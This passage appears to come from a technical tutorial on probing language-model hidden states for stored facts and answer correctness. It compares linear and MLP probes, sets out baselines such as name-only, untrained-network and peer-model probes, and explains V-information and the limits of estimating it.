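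Their AUROC fell to 0.499 once they removed the difference-of-means direction, but this result is also less informative than it looks. Without that direction, the two classes have the same average hidden state, so every weighted sum of hidden-state components has the same average in both. A linear probe would then score near chance however much information remained.

However, covariance estimates are poor when there are few examples per dimension. Even if every direction truly had a variance of 1, a covariance matrix estimated from 8,000 people in 4,096 dimensions would have variances from about 0.08 to 2.9. LDA divides by these numbers, so it would greatly overweight some directions because of estimation error alone. LDA therefore needs shrinkage in the running example.

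Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had 280 to 600 training examples per dimension. They used three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and sampled up to 32 different answers to each trivia question. They were concerned that a probe could predict correctness from features such as an answer's length. So they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained probes to predict whether that word was appropriate. This gave four classes of equal size:

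- right answers marked "True" (appropriate)
- right answers marked "False" (inappropriate)
- wrong answers marked "True" (inappropriate)
- wrong answers marked "False" (appropriate)

A probe cannot classify a pair from the answer or the appended word alone, because each appears equally often in appropriate and inappropriate pairs. The table lists the MLP's AUROC first, then the best linear probe's. The probes were trained only on TriviaQA, so the other two columns test them on new data sets.

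| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.759, 0.711 | 0.745, 0.703 | 0.653, 0.558 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.687, 0.610 | 0.710, 0.633 | 0.678, 0.661 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.732, 0.632 | 0.678, 0.671 | 0.573, 0.672 |

The MLP scored highest in every case except Qwen on PopQA, where all three linear probes beat it. Difference of means did best there, although it had scored only 0.541 on the TriviaQA validation data. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things with ambiguous names, and about 16% of Qwen's answers were requests for clarification, which were labeled wrong. Those labels may partly explain the result.

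Bhandari and colleagues also tested the covariance explanation. Training LDA on the full 1.2 million examples instead of 20,000 raised its TriviaQA score from 0.557 to 0.610 for Llama and from 0.599 to 0.632 for Qwen. With the full set, shrinkage changed the scores by at most 0.01, so poor covariance estimates cannot explain the remaining gap. The linear probes may still not have been the best possible, because logistic regression trailed LDA by 0.03 to 0.04 on validation data in all three models, which is surprising for two linear probes with so many examples.

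The four-class labels raise a bigger difficulty because they form the XOR pattern. If the hidden state held the answer's correctness and the appended word as separate linear features, with no feature combining them, a linear probe would score 0.5. An MLP could combine the two features itself, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their MLPs may be doing this.

An MLP could also use cues in the answer, such as its length. Suppose 70% of short answers were right and 70% of long ones wrong. An MLP that judged "True" appropriate after short answers and "False" appropriate after long ones would be right 70% of the time. Balancing the classes prevents this only for probes that cannot combine the answer's length with the word that follows it.

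There is some evidence that the MLPs learned more than such cues. Ordinary MLP probes, trained to predict correctness without an appended word, did better than these MLPs on TriviaQA for Gemma and Llama but worse in five of the six tests on new data sets. The ordinary probes may have relied more on cues specific to TriviaQA, but the difference could also arise because the two kinds of probe read different tokens.

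For Gemma, Bhandari and colleagues also retrained the MLP on fewer dimensions, keeping only the directions in which the training hidden states were largest. With 64 of the 2,304 dimensions, the AUROC fell only from 0.759 to 0.719 on TriviaQA and from 0.745 to 0.732 on HaluEval, but on PopQA it fell from 0.653 to 0.585. With 16 dimensions, it was still 0.688 on TriviaQA but indistinguishable from chance on PopQA. Choosing a low-rank probe by its score on familiar data would therefore have discarded most of the signal that carried over to obscure subjects.

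*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) has a comparison closer to attribute probing, because its labels had many values. The researchers probed six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters for the misconception behind a wrong answer to a school mathematics question. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over all classes. A perfect score is 1.

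On 565 examples of 23 misconceptions, the MLP did worse than logistic regression in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.024. On a second data set, with 15,384 examples of 25 mathematical concepts, the MLP did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032. The first set has fewer examples than the hidden states have dimensions, so a linear probe could already fit any labelling of it, and the MLP's extra capacity could add little. The number of examples may not fully explain the difference, because the two tasks also differ and the larger set comes from only 3,846 questions.

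Results from a small data set therefore cannot establish that a fact is encoded linearly, though they can justify using a linear probe, since an MLP is unlikely to do better with so little data. When labels are very scarce, a low-rank probe can be better than a full linear one. Lee and colleagues found that a three-dimensional linear probe did better than full logistic regression with 200 examples or fewer and worse with 500 or more.

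More elaborate methods need the same comparison. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) controlled for a spurious pattern in a popular data set and found that the leading detectors of false statements then did no better than linear probes.

### Which attributes are linear

These studies mostly concern correctness, and their results may not apply to the value of a fact. Evidence suggests that many attributes are close to linear, but some are not.

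Lei and Cooper trained linear regressions to predict properties of chemical elements, such as atomic number and group, from the hidden states of Llama models. The predictions were good in the middle layers and again in the last layers. Each element appeared in 11 differently worded prompts, so the scores measure performance on new elements only if each split between training and test data kept all 11 prompts for an element together.

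The layers from which a linear probe could read a fact also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for an element's atomic number, the probe could read the element's group from the middle layers as well as when the prompt asked for the group, but much less well from the later layers. A nonlinear probe might recover more from the later layers, but it is simpler to probe an earlier layer.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) covers far more kinds of fact. For each relation, such as "capital of", it uses one linear map plus a constant to approximate how the model computes the answer from the hidden state of a name. For almost half the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model more than 60% of the time. For others, such as a company's chief executive, the map was often wrong even though the model answered correctly.

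*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) repeated this with a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, and 28 relations. It derived each map from only eight examples, by averaging how the model's output responds to small changes in the hidden state. The maps' predictions matched the model's for 21 of 24 countries' capitals (87.5%), but for only 7.5% of people's fathers.

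To find what distinguishes the two, they used a second readout, made without any information about the relation, to measure how strongly a name alone evoked the model's answer. The linear map tended to work better for relations where names evoked the answer more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across relations. So linearity may depend less on the type of fact than on how prominent the fact is for the people or places in question.

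Some of the agreement was easy to achieve. For universities, the model's answer was the token "University" for 54 of 91 people. The map also did better than expected at predicting gender from a first name, where there are only two possible answers. Agreement would also be easier to achieve for birthplace in the running example, which has only four possible answers.

A low score for one of these maps doesn't show that an attribute probe would fail. The map comes from eight examples and has to reproduce the model's answer, right or wrong, from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. An attribute probe can learn from thousands of labelled people and chooses among only a few values. But the maps' scores range from 7.5% to 87.5%, which is a good reason to test linearity separately for each attribute.

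### Interpreting a gap between linear and MLP probes

Suppose the researcher in the running example adds an MLP probe. On test people, the linear probe's loss is 0.5 bits at both layers. The MLP's loss is also 0.5 bits at layer A, but only 0.3 bits at layer B. The 0.2-bit difference at layer B could mean that the linear probe is badly fitted, that the MLP is doing computation the model has not done, or that the model stores birthplaces nonlinearly.

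The first possibility is the easiest to check. The researcher should refit logistic regression with a range of penalties, try LDA with shrinkage, and choose between them on a validation group of people. If the best of these also reaches 0.3 bits, the gap was a fitting problem. The linear probe in the running example has the same loss on training and test people, so it is not overfitting, but its penalty may be too strong. If so, weakening it should lower both losses. If only the training loss falls, the probe is starting to overfit. More training data may still help, as it did for LDA in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments.

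To test whether the MLP is computing the answer, the researcher can train both probes on inputs the model has barely processed, such as the input embeddings of the name's tokens or hidden states from an untrained copy of the model. If the MLP leads by 0.2 bits there too, it can probably get that much by combining pieces of the name. If it doesn't lead, that is weaker evidence that the MLP isn't computing the answer, because the trained model may have made those pieces easier to combine.

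A researcher who suspects a particular computation can test for it more directly. For the four-class labels, one could train a linear probe for correctness at the appended word, then give a small MLP only that probe's output and the word. If this MLP matched the full MLP's 0.759 for Gemma, combining two linear features would suffice to explain the score. A second small MLP, given only the answer's length and the word, would show how high a score the length cue could produce.

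If these checks don't explain the gap, a nonlinear encoding becomes more plausible, but it still needs positive evidence. The researcher can propose a specific shape, relabel the data to match it and test whether a linear probe then works. For a circle, the probe would predict the two coordinates instead of the number. For birthplaces, people from one country might form two clusters, perhaps for two language communities, with people from other countries in between. The researcher could find the clusters among people in the training set, give each cluster its own label, train a linear probe on the five labels and add the two clusters' probabilities to get the country's probability. If the probe's loss on the test set fell to about 0.3 bits, the clusters would explain the MLP's advantage.

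Changing the hidden state can then show whether the model responds to the proposed shape. Lei and Cooper placed the elements on a spiral, with atomic number along its length and group as the angle. They used the other elements to predict an element's hidden state from its place on the spiral. They then gave Llama 3.1 70B an unfinished sentence about an unnamed element's atomic number, and replaced the layer 20 hidden state at the sentence's last token with the prediction. With two versions of the spiral, more than 70% of the model's answers were within 2 of the correct atomic number. The model did poorly when they shuffled the atomic numbers or the angles.

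## Subtracting what names, questions and other models already predict

A probe can predict the birthplaces of people it has never seen without using anything the model stores about them, because a surname hints at a country. Similarly, a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is correct can learn that some kinds of question are hard. Researchers measure how well such cues alone predict the label by training a baseline, a second classifier whose input contains the cue but not the fact. They count only the probe's improvement over this baseline as evidence of what the model encodes. Few inputs contain the cue without any information about the fact, so the choice of baseline affects the conclusion.

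### The most common value and the name

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common value. In the running example, it is right for 25% of people and has a loss of 2 bits. It corrects only for uneven labels, but these can matter a lot for correctness probes. For example, Llama 3 8B answered only 19% of the questions correctly in one data set used in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025).

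A name baseline is a probe given only the person's name or its input embedding. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) showed in *E-BERT* how much can be predicted from a name. For example, BERT predicted "Italian" as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To remove questions that a name makes easy, they had BERT complete sentences about the language, country or city in which a first name or surname is common. If the right answer was among the top three completions for either name, they deleted the question. This removed 56% of the questions about nationality and 58% of those about native language.

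The deletions and a filter for answers contained in the name, as in "Apple Watch", together cut the smaller BERT model's average score from 29.2% to 20.2%. The person-name filter accounted for only 2.1 points of the drop, but it applied to just seven kinds of fact.

Filtering is a harsher test than subtracting a baseline. It keeps people whose names point to the wrong country and drops many whose names point to the right one. A probe that relies on surnames could score below chance on the people who remain, and even a probe that reads the fact may score lower if it also gives weight to the surname. The filtered group is therefore better as a second test than as a replacement for the full group.

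Suppose a name baseline in the running example gets the right country for 55% of test people, with a loss of 1.4 bits. The linear probe's loss is 0.5 bits at either layer, so it does 0.9 bits better than the name. (The bits that the hidden state adds to the name can differ slightly from this, and measuring them takes a probe that receives both, a method called conditional probing.) It also helps to compare the improvement with the most that any probe could have achieved:

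share of headroom = (probe score − baseline score) / (best possible score − baseline score)

With a best possible loss of zero, the share is 0.9/1.4, or 64%.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this kind of correction to Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, which predict the locations of places and the dates of people and events from Llama 2's hidden states. For places in the world and in the United States, the spelling of the name accounted for half to two thirds of the raw R². The probes still explained 63% to 77% of the variance that spelling left unexplained. For places in New York City, where R² was only about 0.22 for the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores could not distinguish a map of the city from cues in the names.

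A name baseline can be too weak. The hidden state at the last token depends on the whole name, but Ravfogel and colleagues gave their baseline only the last token's input embedding. The baseline therefore could not use a first name, which may explain some of the main probe's improvement over it. A fair baseline receives every token of the name and is tuned the same way as the main probe.

A baseline can also be too strong. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran published probing analyses with static word embeddings, which give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it. These embeddings also passed controls, such as keyword baselines, that earlier studies had used to rule out a lexical explanation, so they are a useful check on claims that a model has an internal map or timeline. But a vector for a person's full name can contain the birthplace itself. When Poerner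 and colleagues replaced names with vectors trained on Wikipedia's text and links, filtering lowered BERT's score only from 29.1% to 28.2%. Subtracting a baseline built on such vectors would remove the fact along with the cue. For birthplaces, the baseline should use only parts of names that many people share.

### The same network with random weights

Another baseline keeps the model's architecture but replaces its trained weights with random ones. Conneau and colleagues used it to study sentence vectors, and Zhang and Bowman (2018) later applied it to individual words in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including language modelling and translation, and left others untrained. They then trained MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units to predict each word's part of speech from the networks' hidden states. The table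 gives the probes' percentage accuracy on the first layer of an untrained network and of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences, along with the accuracy of a lookup that gives each word its most common tag in the probe's training data.

| Probe training data | Lookup | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
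| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

Training the network added only 2.9 points when the probe had all the data, but 20.3 points when it had 1%, where the untrained network did worse than the lookup. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data could recover the neighbouring words from an untrained network's hidden state and memorise which combinations went with which tags. When they trained probes to identify those neighbours, the probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained networks' lead in tagging could not come from word identity alone. The amount of data a probe needed separated the networks far better than its final accuracy did. Description length expresses this difference as a single number.

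An untrained network passes on the tokens of a name in the same way. In the running example, a probe on an untrained copy might learn which surnames go with which countries and reach a loss of 1.6 bits, slightly worse than the name baseline because random weights make the tokens harder to read. If the researcher used only the untrained copy as the baseline, the improvement would seem to be 1.1 bits instead of 0.9.

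Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used untrained copies of seven models as baselines for finding names in text. They considered a control task awkward because a name can span several words. At the best layers, the trained models scored 38 to 80 F1 points higher than their untrained copies. In Swahili, the gap was 73 to 80 points for the three largest models and 39 to 47 for the four smaller ones. The large models may encode names better, but names may also be harder to read from their untrained copies. Because a lower baseline would also widen the gap, the gap is hard to interpret without both scores.

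Neither an untrained copy nor a name baseline controls for general knowledge about names. A trained model may represent a rare Polish surname similarly to common Polish surnames, so a probe could place someone with that surname in Poland even if the surname never appeared in the probe's training data. The probe would then beat both baselines even though the model had stored nothing about that person.

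To measure this, the researcher can invent people by combining the first name of one test person with the surname of another from the same country. After checking that no well-known person has the resulting name, the researcher can run it through the trained model. The model cannot have stored a birthplace for someone who doesn't exist. If the original probe picked the shared country for 65% of the invented people and the correct country for 85% of the real ones, only the 20-point difference would depend on who the person is.

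### What the question gives away

Correctness probes need a baseline for what the question, rather than the name, already predicts. Seo and colleagues identified several cues to whether a model will answer correctly. A model can guess correctly half the time when a question has two options, and it may be better at science than history. Some data sets list only one of several right answers, so marking is harsher for some kinds of question. Balancing the labels, as Bhandari and colleagues did with four classes, can neutralise such cues for linear probes, but only if the researcher can build suitable pairs.

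To measure the cues without listing them all, Seo and colleagues used a text-embedding model, which turns a passage into one vector. This one had only 22.7 million parameters, so they assumed it could recognise a question's topic and type but would store few of the facts. A classifier given only the embedding vectors, and not Llama 3 8B's hidden states, predicted whether Llama would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six data sets.

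They then compared these results with those of MLP probes on Llama's own states, and repeated the comparison with training and test sets that shared no topics. The table gives the AUROCs for ParaRel, which has short factual questions, and Explain, which asks for longer answers. The last column is calculated from these AUROCs.

| Data set | Embedding model | Probe on Llama | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
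| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 35% |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 30% |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 50% |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 17% |

On ParaRel, the probe's lead over the embedding model rose from 0.06 to 0.13 on new topics. Seo and colleagues took such increases as a sign that probes make more use of information about the model when the question is less informative. But a baseline of 0.826 leaves little room for a lead, and as a share of the room available, the lead fell slightly. On Explain, both the lead and this share fell sharply. So the probes found something that the embedding model missed, but these results do not show that they found more of it on new topics.

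### What another model's hidden states predict

A small embedding model may miss cues in a question that a larger model would detect. Ashuach and colleagues therefore used other language models of similar size to the targets as baselines. The target models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each answered factual questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA and mathematics problems from MATH and GSM1K.

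The researchers trained linear probes on every fifth layer to predict which questions a target model would answer correctly, and averaged the AUROC over layers. A self-probe used the target's own hidden states. An external probe used those of one of the other two models, or of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, as it processed the same question. The table shows the self-probe's lead over the best external probe, first on all questions and then on those where the models disagreed (one answered correctly and the other did not).

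| Target | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.017, 0.023 | 0.018, 0.034 | 0.021, 0.025 | −0.006, −0.010 | −0.025, −0.035 |
| Llama | 0.002, 0.032 | 0.000, 0.018 | −0.012, 0.020 | −0.005, −0.011 | −0.014, 0.012 |
| Qwen | −0.005, 0.016 | −0.010, 0.015 | −0.007, 0.015 | 0.000, −0.004 | −0.011, −0.060 |

When all questions were included, only Gemma's self-probes had a clear lead, and only on factual questions. Gemma's hidden states were usually the best external predictor of whether the other models answered correctly, so its lead may simply mean that it represents the questions better.

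The models agreed on 77% to 83% of the factual questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong. This agreement can hide information specific to the target model. Suppose Gemma and Llama answer questions about the birthplaces of the 2,000 test people and agree on 1,600. A probe that perfectly predicted from Llama's hidden states whether Llama would be right would also be correct about Gemma for those 1,600 people (80%) and wrong for the other 400, without any information about Gemma.

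Where the two models disagreed, self-probes led in all nine factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034, and every lead was statistically significant. In mathematics they had no consistent lead. The GSM1K results are the least certain, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its problems.

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions and used the disagreements only for testing. If they had also trained on disagreements alone, Gemma would have been right in the training data exactly when Llama was wrong. A probe on Llama's hidden states could then have learned to detect when Llama would succeed and predict the opposite for Gemma. It might have matched the self-probe with no information about Gemma.

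Testing only on disagreements introduces the opposite bias. If a probe learned from the full data to treat signs of Llama's success as signs of Gemma's, those signs will lead to wrong predictions whenever the two models disagree. Part of the self-probe's lead over a peer model may therefore come from information about the peer. This bias matters less in the comparison with the embedding model, which answers no questions. The self-probes also beat that baseline in all nine cases.

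The leads are small. The reported shares of headroom imply that the self-probes' AUROC on factual disagreements was only about 0.50 to 0.57, averaged over layers. That average includes early layers, where the self-probes had almost no lead. The lead became reliable about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network and grew from there. The three original models' self-probes led by 0.030 to 0.081 when each probe was at its best layer and the larger Qwen 3 32B was added as another possible baseline.

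MLP self-probes also led in all nine factual comparisons and had no consistent lead in mathematics, so the result does not depend on using linear probes. The results were less clear-cut with Qwen 3 32B as the target. Averaged over layers, its self-probes led by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but did not lead on Mintaka.

Much of what the probes detected on the full test sets was the target model's familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran those through the model, and trained new probes on the results. On the three factual data sets, the new probes had 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On GSM1K they did no better than chance, perhaps because the difficulty of a word problem depends more on its structure than on its vocabulary.

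A peer model is a much worse baseline for a probe that predicts an attribute, such as a person's birthplace, than for one that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly, which is a fact about Gemma. A person's birthplace is the same whichever model encodes it, and Gemma and Llama may both have learned it from the same web pages. If probes on both models predict 85% of birthplaces, the difference between their scores is zero, even though both models may encode nearly all of those birthplaces. The comparison can show which model makes birthplaces more accessible, but equal scores are not evidence that either model lacks them.

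### Task format and wording

A probe can score perfectly by using a cue unrelated to the property of interest. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems each in deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 told the three kinds of reasoning apart with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a different benchmark, so the probe could just as well have been detecting vocabulary, layout or the number of answer options.

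Sahoo and colleagues used regression to remove everything in the hidden states that the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response could predict linearly. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation, but the test cannot establish this because each benchmark always coincides with one kind of reasoning, so removing what the benchmark predicts also removes what the kind of reasoning predicts. A linear probe would then probably fall to chance whatever information remained, as when Lee and colleagues removed the difference-of-means direction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real signal, and suggest removing only what the number of options and the response length predict.

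Their data therefore show that the 100% result is uninformative, but the model may still represent the three kinds of reasoning separately. Testing this would require all three kinds in the same format. The running example avoids this problem because the model processes every name in the same way. If the Swedish names had come from encyclopedia entries and the others from news reports, a probe could have identified the Swedish names from the writing style alone.

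Wording can also affect how accessible the information is. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in ten models. They added typos and stray punctuation to the statements, changed the word order, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each version, so a drop in score could not be due to a probe failing to transfer from the original wording. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to the model.

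For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original statements of a simple true-or-false data set, and it fell as perplexity rose. The standardised slope was −0.43 for linear probes and −0.46 for MLPs, so the MLPs' extra capacity did not prevent the decline. The MLP's slope was far steeper on exam questions from MMLU, at −1.76. Scores were higher when the test included only MMLU questions the model had answered correctly, but they still fell with rising perplexity at nearly the same rate.

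Haller and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models' knowledge depends on a superficial resemblance to their training text. That fits the results for changed word order, but typos can garble a name so badly that the model cannot identify the subject of the statement. The model may then still encode the fact but fail to retrieve it. Translation lowered the AUROC sharply while barely changing perplexity, so perplexity does not explain all the results either. Whatever the explanation, a score from one template may not hold for other wordings.

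### Choosing the baselines

If a baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the model encodes the fact, though the model may still encode it. The probe needs to outscore the strongest baseline that doesn't contain the fact itself.

For an attribute probe, the researcher should:

1. Put every entity in the same format, and calculate the accuracy and loss of always predicting the most common value.
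2. Train a name baseline on all the tokens of each name, with the same training entities as the main probe and equally careful tuning.
3. Probe the same layer of several untrained copies of the network, each with different random weights.
4. Test the main probe on invented names to see how much general knowledge about names could contribute.
5. Report the loss of the probe and of each baseline, along with the share of headroom above the strongest one. Another language model belongs here only if the aim is to compare models.

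For a correctness probe, the equivalent steps are:

1. Report how often the model is right, and use AUROC so that uneven labels don't inflate the score.
2. Train a classifier on a text-embedding model's vectors for the same questions, then repeat the comparison on new topics and without two-option questions.
3. Train external probes on at least one other language model of similar size. Train every probe on all the training questions, then report results for the full test set and for the disagreements, with the number of questions in each.
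4. Repeat the measurement with reworded questions, training new probes on the new wording to separate a failure to transfer from a loss of accessible information.

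## Measuring the information a chosen probe family can use

The linear probe in the running example has a loss of 0.5 bits at both layers, but better training might lower that loss. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines V-information, which depends on the kind of probe but not on how well a particular probe is trained.

### Families, entropy and information

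A predictive family V is the set of functions a researcher allows as probes. Each function *f* takes either a hidden state *h* or an empty input ∅ and returns a probability for every possible value of the fact. Given *h*, it assigns the value *y* the probability *f*[*h*](*y*). The linear family in the running example contains the function softmax(W*h* + b) for every W and b.

Xu and colleagues require a family to have a property they call optional ignorance. If one member can output a certain set of probabilities for some input, another member must output those same probabilities for every input, including the empty one. A linear probe can do this by setting W to zero and letting b determine the probabilities. Without b, the family would fail this requirement, because setting W to zero would give each country a probability of 1/4 even if half the people came from one country.

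The V-entropy is the lowest average loss within the family without any input:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[∅](Y)]

The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss with the hidden state as input:

H_V(Y | *h*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[*h*](Y)]

Here E is the average over the population, and inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that members of the family can reach or approach. V-information is the difference:

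I_V(*h* → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | *h*)

V-information cannot be negative, because optional ignorance lets the probe disregard the hidden state. It is zero if the hidden state and the fact are independent. Its notation includes an arrow because the amount can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. For example, cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, so a family limited to feasible computations can predict the output from the input but not the other way around.

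Enlarging a family cannot raise either entropy. If both the original and the enlarged family can match the frequencies of the four countries, H_V(Y) is 2 bits for both, so the enlarged family has at least as much V-information.

### Two special cases

If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. Such a family includes the function that returns the true probabilities, so its conditional V-entropy is H(Y | *h*), by the identity that Zhu and Rudzicz used. In the running example, V-information is then 2 bits at every layer.

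The other case concerns numerical facts, such as birth years. Suppose every member of the family predicts a normal distribution with a variance of ½, centred on a weighted sum of the hidden state. The loss, using natural logarithms, is then the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, leaving the variance of Y minus the smallest mean squared error, or

I_V(*h* → Y) = R² × Var(Y)

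The R² of a linear regression is a form of V-information divided by the variance of the target. Without that division, this V-information depends on the target's unit. If birth years have a standard deviation of 20 years and R² is 0.7, it is 0.7 × 400 = 280 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the same data are in decades, it is 2.8 nats, because the probe family fixes the variance of its predictions at ½ whatever the unit. Either measure can rank layers for a single fact, but R² is better for comparing different facts.

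### How computation creates usable information

Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how V-information differs from mutual information. An encrypted message carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But a program that classifies ordinary text can predict almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decrypting the message therefore creates V-information for that program, even though, by the data processing inequality, it cannot add mutual information.

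For example, suppose a hidden state consists of two independent random bits, *a* and *b*, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 when they differ. A linear probe can do no better than give each label a probability of 1/2, so V-information for linear probes is 0 bits. The next layer adds a third number, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The label now equals a weighted sum of the three numbers, *a* + *b* − 2 ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). Scaling up a linear probe's weights can therefore bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so V-information rises to 1 bit even though the layer received no new input.

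A language model can do the same for a stored fact. In the running example, a linear probe on the name's input embeddings has a loss of 1.4 bits, so these embeddings have 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 bits of V-information about the birthplace. Layer A has 1.5 bits. The layers up to A have used what the weights store about particular people and about names in general to make another 0.9 bits readable by a linear probe. Later layers can reduce V-information by mixing the fact with other information.

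### Estimating it with two probes

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, set out the estimate as a short procedure. Adapted to attribute probes, it has four steps:

1. Choose the family and split the data by person.
2. Fit a probe with no input to the training labels. For a linear probe, this means learning only b.
3. Train a second probe from the same family on the hidden states to minimise cross-entropy, using separate validation people to prevent overfitting.
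4. Measure both probes' average loss on the test people and subtract the second from the first.

With four equally common countries, the first probe has a loss of 2 bits. The linear probe has a loss of 0.5 bits at each layer, so its estimated V-information is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits at both. The MLP in the earlier comparison had losses of 0.5 bits at layer A and 0.3 bits at layer B. Suppose a larger MLP lowers these to 0.45 and 0.20 bits. The table shows V-information in bits for each family.

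| Family | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Smaller MLP | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| Larger MLP | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| All functions | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The layers hold equal usable information about birthplaces for linear probes and for the unrestricted family, but layer B holds 0.25 bits more for the larger MLP. Saying that layer B holds more usable information is therefore incomplete without specifying the probe family.

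The statement also has to name the population, because V-information is an average over it. If the population were exactly these 10,000 people, a large enough MLP could store every birthplace and reach 2 bits. Testing on new people estimates V-information for the wider population they came from.

Training rarely finds the best member of a family, so the loss on new people tends to be too high and the estimate too low. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum for families as large as language models. When one family contains another, comparing their losses provides a check. An MLP with enough ReLU units contains the whole linear family, because the difference between two units can reproduce any weighted sum. If the trained MLP still has a higher loss on new people than the linear probe, the linear estimate is the better lower bound for both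 families.

### Too few people

Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the estimation error:

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. N is the number of examples, and B is the largest absolute value of any log-probability. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family's log-probabilities can match random plus and minus signs on N examples. It is the term that grows as the family gets larger.

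The bound applies to an estimate Î_V computed by fitting each probe and measuring its loss on the same examples, not to the held-out estimate in the four steps, but it still shows how much data a guarantee requires. If no probe may give any country a probability below 1%, B is 6.6 bits. At 95% confidence, the second term alone is then 0.40 bits for 8,000 people and 1.6 bits for 500. Typical errors are much smaller than these worst cases, but the bound is too loose to confirm the 0.25-bit difference between layers.

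The first term can make the bound useless. Cover's theorem implies that an unpenalised linear probe in the running example could fit any two-way labelling of 4,096 people. Its training loss for a two-way fact, such as hemisphere of birth, would approach zero even if the hidden states were random vectors. The in-sample estimate would then be the full entropy of the labels, although the true value would be zero.

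On new people, the estimate is instead too low. A probe trained on too few people can become overconfident, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, a probe might be right about 85% of test people with near certainty, but give the true country a probability of only 1 in 10,000 for the rest. The loss on each mistake is then 13.3 bits, so the average loss is about 2 bits and the estimated V-information is about zero, despite the 85% accuracy.

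Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After ten passes through the training data, every model's estimated V-information on the test set was at its lowest, but accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. Validation loss is therefore a better basis than accuracy for choosing the penalty and the stopping point.

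The estimate can be slightly negative when the true value is zero. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for flaws in data sets, treats estimates below 0.01 bits as zero. That threshold would be too low for the running example. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.8 bits across people, its average over 2,000 test people has a standard error of about 0.018 bits. To compare two layers, the researcher should compute the difference in loss for each person and then average, which removes the variation that both layers share.

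### What the hidden state adds to the name

Subtracting the name baseline from the probe at layer A gave 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 bits. This compares two separate probes, one on the name and one on the hidden state. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed giving the second probe both inputs. For a baseline input B, the conditional V-information is

I_V(*h* → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, *h*)

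The first probe receives the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state, and the second receives the baseline and the hidden state side by side. Both probes must be able to ignore either input. An MLP whose first layer has fixed random weights would not qualify, because that layer mixes the two inputs before the probe can separate them.

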